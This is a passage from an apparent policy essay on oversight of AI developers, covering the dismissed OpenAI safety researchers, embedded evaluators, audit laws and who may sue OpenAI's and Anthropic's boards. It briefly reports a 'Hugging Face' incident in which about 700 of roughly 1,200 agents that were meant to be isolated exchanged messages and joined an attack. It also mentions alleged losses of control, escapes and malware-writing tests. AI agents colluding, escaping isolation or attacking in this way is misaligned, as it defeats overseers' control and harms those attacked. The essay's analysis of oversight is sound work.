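Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she wrote that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that she had asked IT staff to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked again for the access to be removed.

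OpenAI rejected these accounts. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, it said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It published no specific examples, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and forgives good-faith mistakes.

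Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company might withhold strong evidence to protect its secrets or its former employees' privacy, but one without evidence could give the same answer. The researchers give more detail, but they are describing their own conduct, and Wang acknowledges that she opened a message not meant for her.

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. The directors are well placed to check this claim, since they must know whether the researchers coordinated with them. They could also ask for the file from OpenAI's investigation and compare it with the open letter.

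OpenAI's public replies that week came from its research leaders, and news reports mentioned none from the board or the SSC. The directors may have been looking into the matter privately. But OpenAI cited only its own investigation, and a board with independent auditors could have asked them to check it.

SB 53 might protect some of what the researchers did. It could cover Korbak's warnings to his managers if they described a danger serious enough to meet the law's definition, but it probably would not cover his conversations with METR, because METR is not a listed recipient. The law therefore gives the least protection to employees who help outsiders investigate.

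Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could make other employees more reluctant to talk. The three wrote that the company was developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that their former colleagues no longer know what they may discuss with outside experts. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing rules for staff who work with evaluators. It could also require the SSC to review the evidence before the company dismisses any employee who is an evaluator's main contact. These reviews would take some of the committee's time, but such dismissals should be rare.

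### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing access inside a developer. The evaluator can follow a model through training and internal testing instead of receiving a finished version shortly before launch. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and on September 12 Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's registration statement that the company will host them regardless of what others do, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

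On October 9, OpenAI's research leaders repeated the commitment while the company was still finalising contracts with assessors. ITPro later reported an agreement with four firms. How useful these assessors are to a board will depend on details the September pledges left open, such as who receives their findings first, whether they may publish without permission, and who can end their access.

The review of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, shows how much outsiders can add to what a board knows. OpenAI let their researchers examine internal records, and KJZZ reports that their findings helped reveal the scale of the attack. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. Because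 the reviewers published a report, OpenAI's directors could read it without relying on a manager's summary.

The reviewers called their investigation "brief". They arrived after the damage was done, and they saw internal records because OpenAI chose to give them access. Their main technical contact was Korbak, whom the company later dismissed. If evaluators depend on one employee to explain the logs and find the right files, executives can weaken the review by moving or dismissing that person, whatever their reason.

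METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have thought it had no role in an employment dispute, but an evaluator that wants future access to a developer also has a reason to avoid criticising it. The three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with outside auditors. OpenAI replied that close collaboration with independent safety organisations would remain a core part of its safety work.

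Accounting has a stronger arrangement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee of a US listed company, rather than management, to appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor. A mission-controlled developer could give its safety committee the same role for an outside safety evaluator. Executives could check the evaluator's draft report for secrets before publication, but directors would receive the full version at the same time as the executives. The company would also need the committee's consent to end the evaluator's access.

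### Illinois's audit law

Illinois's audit law, Senate Bill 315, is a firmer basis for outside checks than a voluntary contract with an evaluator or the voluntary White House accord. A developer can let a contract lapse when the evaluator becomes inconvenient, but it can't simply cancel an audit that the law requires.

For a legally required audit to be useful to directors, they need the auditor's full findings, and the auditor needs to examine internal tests as well as launches. If the rules let a developer's executives choose the auditor, they could pick a lenient one.

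### What the extra information costs

Giving more people access to a model's code or security logs increases the risk that these will be leaked or stolen. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long they have it, and having them read the most sensitive material in a secure room from which they can't take copies. These precautions make it harder to investigate freely, since an auditor with two days in such a room may not have time to work out which logs she needs to request.

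Audits can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay may be in the company's interest. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But a developer competing with several others won't always recover what it loses by waiting.

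Managers may respond to more scrutiny by writing less down. An engineer who expects an auditor to read her notes might describe a worrying result to her team lead in person, leaving no record for auditors or directors to inspect. OpenAI's plan for auditors who are also "trusted advisors" could encourage people to speak more openly. But the closer auditors get to the managers they advise, the harder it is to report those managers to the board.

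Finally, directors may receive more reports than they can read. If each of the four sources sent a 30-page report every month, a director who spent three minutes on each page would need 72 hours a year to read them, about a quarter of the time a busy director gives to a company. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue" and recommends that the people who check a company coordinate their work and combine their reports where they can. Whoever combines the reports decides what to leave out, so the board should give that job to its own staff and let directors read the originals.

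## Who can hold the board to account

Auditors, evaluators and employees can tell directors that a model is dangerous, but they can't make the directors act. Suppose the board in the hypothetical launch reads and understands the full malware finding, but approves the launch anyway because the company wants the revenue. Shareholders would normally punish a bad board, but a mission-controlled developer limits their power so that they can't push the board towards profit. This may leave the board accountable to no one.

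A court could intervene only if somebody with the right to sue brings a case, so the board's accountability depends largely on who has that right.

### Who may sue over a charity's mission

US law leaves enforcement against charities mainly to state attorneys general, because a charity that any member of the public could sue might spend its money on lawyers. In California, section 5142 of the Corporations Code also allows a nonprofit's directors, officers and members to sue over a breach of charitable trust, along with people who have a contractual or property interest in the assets and anyone the attorney general authorises.

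Directors are the most useful people on this list because they see what happens inside the organization. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of trustees sued to stop the majority from turning a college of osteopathy into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court let the suit proceed, partly because an attorney general may never hear about wrongdoing inside a charity.

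On that reasoning, Kolter or Christiano could go to court if the Foundation's other nine directors abandoned the mission. But the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director sue on a company's behalf when its stockholders could do so. A charity has no stockholders, so the court might decide differently for the Foundation, but a dissenting director couldn't count on it.

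Donors usually lose control of their money once they have given it, unless they attached conditions that a court will enforce.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million when it was a nonprofit and sued it in 2024. The Media Line's *Federal Jury Dismisses Elon Musk’s $150 Billion Lawsuit Against OpenAI as Untimely* reports that he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching their fiduciary duties and abandoning the mission for a business backed by Microsoft. He also claimed Altman had taken his donations while concealing plans to build a profit-driven company. Altman denied this in court. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

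On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately. The verdict covered Musk's claims against Altman, Brockman, the Foundation and Microsoft, according to Gulf News' *Jury rules against Musk in blockbuster OpenAI trial*. The jurors found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates for the three counts, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he knew about the for-profit plans for years.

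Walter (2026) points out in *Musk-OpenAI Verdict Shows Value Of Early-Stage Governance* that the case ended without a verdict on the merits. Nobody has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI's directors betrayed the mission, or on how far a charity's board may go in turning its work into a business. There was also testimony about what Altman withheld from the directors, but no ruling on what they should have done about it.

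Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His company xAI has already appealed to that court in a separate trade secrets case. If Musk does appeal, the judges may consider only whether he sued in time.

Time limits make it harder to enforce a mission. A charity can drift from its purpose over a decade in steps that each look modest, so a plaintiff who waits for clear proof may miss the deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, which is longer than Musk had. But by the time of the trial, the state had agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

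### Few regulators for many charities

Attorneys general have broad powers over charities but few people to use them. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), a survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School, counted the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff in state charity offices. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time person. The United States has more than a million charities, or roughly 3,000 for each staff member. Some offices may have grown in the ten years since the count, but few charity lawyers are likely to have much experience testing AI models.

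OpenAI gets far more attention than most charities. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his staff had investigated the company's plans for a year and a half. When he sued OpenAI in November 2026, the complaint listed eight of his lawyers besides himself. A small state could hardly commit that many lawyers or that much time to one charity.

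### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The restructuring agreements require leaders of the Foundation and OpenAI Group to meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices. Not For Private Gain notes that neither the frequency nor the content of these meetings is public.

The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control at OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, or an amendment that reduces the rights of the Class N shares. California also gets notice before either organisation moves its headquarters out of the state. Notice doesn't give an attorney general a veto, so one who objected would have three weeks to understand the proposal and persuade OpenAI or a judge to stop it. The notice requirement doesn't cover launching a model or resuming a dangerous test, so it protects the Foundation's power over the company without checking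 how the Foundation uses that power.

Another term lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, which partly solves the staffing problem. A specialist could read the transcripts of the 400 malware attempts and explain them to the state's lawyers. However, the charity would pay even if the company was at fault, and the expert could study only what the state had obtained.

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least annually. The Fletcher School describes this as a duty of every public benefit corporation, but Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years, so OpenAI's duty comes from the agreements. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and none appears to have come out since, so the public still has no official account of how the Foundation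 oversees the company.

Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also calls for an explanation of how OpenAI would keep its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could probably satisfy the agreement with a much vaguer report because, as The Fletcher School notes, a public benefit corporation's board decides what to disclose about the company's benefits and harms.

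### Money is easier to police than safety

Some of OpenAI's critics published their own grades after the first year. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) concludes that the company met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras.

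Their shareholdings don't prove that the price was unfair or that any of them influenced the deal. But regulators can investigate such questions by finding out who owned what, who voted and what other suppliers charged. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

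They would find it much harder to investigate whether the directors approved a launch too soon, because an adequate safeguard has no market price.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's suit against the Foundation and OpenAI Group claims unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community. Neither claim relies on charity law, so the state doesn't need to prove that any director broke a duty. Even if the state wins, the court might not decide what the directors owed the mission.

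According to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge treated each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 in total, a very small sum for OpenAI. The state's more serious demands are for a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

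California Attorney General Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI thwarted the state's investigation. He claims it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta already had a right to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders but still resorted to subpoenas and then a lawsuit. Like the part-time directors, he depends on the company for most of what he knows about its tests.

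### What stockholders can enforce

Delaware limits which stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue over the board's duty to balance profit against the mission. Under section 367 of the state's corporation law, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at its restructuring, so a 2% stake would have been worth about $10 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation own enough to meet that threshold. The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank probably does too, since it completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, according to The Fletcher School. An employee with $5 million in shares would need many other shareholders to join them. Anthropic is now listed, so its threshold is $2 million, which anyone with about 24,000 shares at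 the offer price of $83 could meet. OpenAI's threshold would also fall to $2 million if it listed its shares.

The people whom the mission protects can't sue under this section. Directors owe no duty under Section 365 to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the company's public benefit or is affected by its conduct. If directors owed such a duty, patients who wanted a medical model released quickly and hospitals that feared a cyberattack could bring opposing suits over the same launch. Delaware avoided this by letting directors consider everyone's interests but allowing only stockholders to sue over how they do so.

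The stockholders who can sue will often want more profit and less caution. Some would not, such as a pension fund that holds shares across the whole economy and would lose far more from an AI disaster than it could gain from one developer's success. But such a fund would have trouble winning a suit. Directors meet the balancing duty if they were informed and disinterested and made a decision that some sensible person would approve. Directors who had read the malware finding and launched anyway could probably pass that test.

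OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions is stricter than the balancing duty. A court might treat the rule as separate from that duty and let any stockholder sue to enforce it, but enforcing it would make the stockholder's own shares less profitable.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement

Anthropic's trustees can replace a majority of its directors, and they have a broad right to request information from the company to judge whether they should. Morley and colleagues explained in 2023 that Anthropic may refuse a request for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees must consult the directors and chief executive before choosing a new trustee, so the people they oversee have a say in who joins them.

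The trustees could themselves neglect their job. They run a purpose trust, which pursues an aim rather than paying money to particular people, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue them. The trust agreement instead allows Anthropic to sue, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Delaware's law on such trusts covers noncharitable purposes, so the state's attorney general probably lacks the authority she has over charities. Anthropic may have changed the agreement's terms since 2023.

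Executives and investors have more reason to sue strict trustees than lenient ones. Both might object if the trustees dismissed directors for approving a launch too quickly. But if the trustees left a board seat empty for months, executives might be content, and few investors would pay lawyers to complain. The right to enforce the agreement therefore makes the trustees answerable mostly to the people whose influence the trust should offset.

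The table applies these rules to a board that knowingly approves an unsafe launch for money, before anybody has suffered harm.

| Who might act | OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI Group's board | Anthropic's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Can sue under charity law | Can use the restructuring agreements or general law | Can use general law only |
| Donor | Usually can't sue | Can't sue | Can't sue |
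| Stockholders | None exist | Can sue with 2% of the shares | Can sue with $2 million of shares |
| The body that elects the directors | The board itself | The Foundation can replace them | The trust can replace its own four |
| Member of the public | Can't sue over the mission | Can't sue over the mission | Can't sue over the mission |

### Public pressure

People who can't sue the board can still object to its decisions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that formed when the company considered ending nonprofit control. OpenAI dropped the idea, but the attorneys general were also pressing the company at the time, so it is unclear how much the coalition contributed.

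Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition, compares OpenAI's case to that of California health insurers that gave up nonprofit status in the 1990s. Those conversions put the charitable money into new foundations, whose separate boards had no need to defend the insurers' conduct. But those foundations gave up any say over the companies, whereas OpenAI's Foundation can still replace the company's directors.

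Criticising an AI developer can be expensive for a nonprofit. During the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal messages and any evidence of links to Musk. OpenAI had a legal reason to ask whether a competitor was paying for the campaign against it, but small organisations may avoid a dispute that requires a lawyer. The OpenAI Foundation also gives money to nonprofits that might criticise it. PICO California, another coalition member, received $450,000 and said the grant came with no unusual limits on advocacy. PICO has continued to press the Foundation for more grants.

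### The case for and against stronger enforcement

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that despite their different structures they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". That is too sweeping, since Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But even a board that is free to resist investors can give in to them, and nobody outside can force it to explain why. This is the best argument for giving public officials more power over these boards.

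However, officials have interests of their own. In 2002 the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it might hurt the local community. He obtained a court order against it, and the trustees abandoned the plan. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders, of whom the trust was the largest, about $2.7 billion. Their estimate is based on share prices, so it leaves out what the town would have lost from a sale, but the trust's purpose was to educate needy children, not to protect local jobs.

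California faces a similar temptation. In 2025, Attorney General Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the concessions he had won, along with safety and the protection of charitable assets. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who forced either company to slow down could damage the state's finances. Bonta still sued OpenAI, so an attorney general can resist this pressure. A different official might overreach and use charity law to punish a developer for its chatbot's political output.

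Stronger enforcement could also make directors timid. After Delaware's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable in 1985, insurance for directors became expensive and hard to get. The state's legislature responded the next year by letting companies protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Few people understand AI safety well enough to sit on these boards, and some would refuse if one bad launch could bankrupt them. Those who agreed to serve might delay harmless models or avoid putting their doubts in writing.

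Public officials can reduce both risks by checking how a board decides rather than whether it decided correctly, and by penalising the company rather than individual directors. They could require OpenAI to list in its annual report every release the SSC delayed and every escape staff reported to the committee. An attorney general could then compare the list with the committee's minutes without having to decide whether a 3% success rate at writing malware is acceptable. This would leave the attorney general less room to replace the board's judgement with their own politics.
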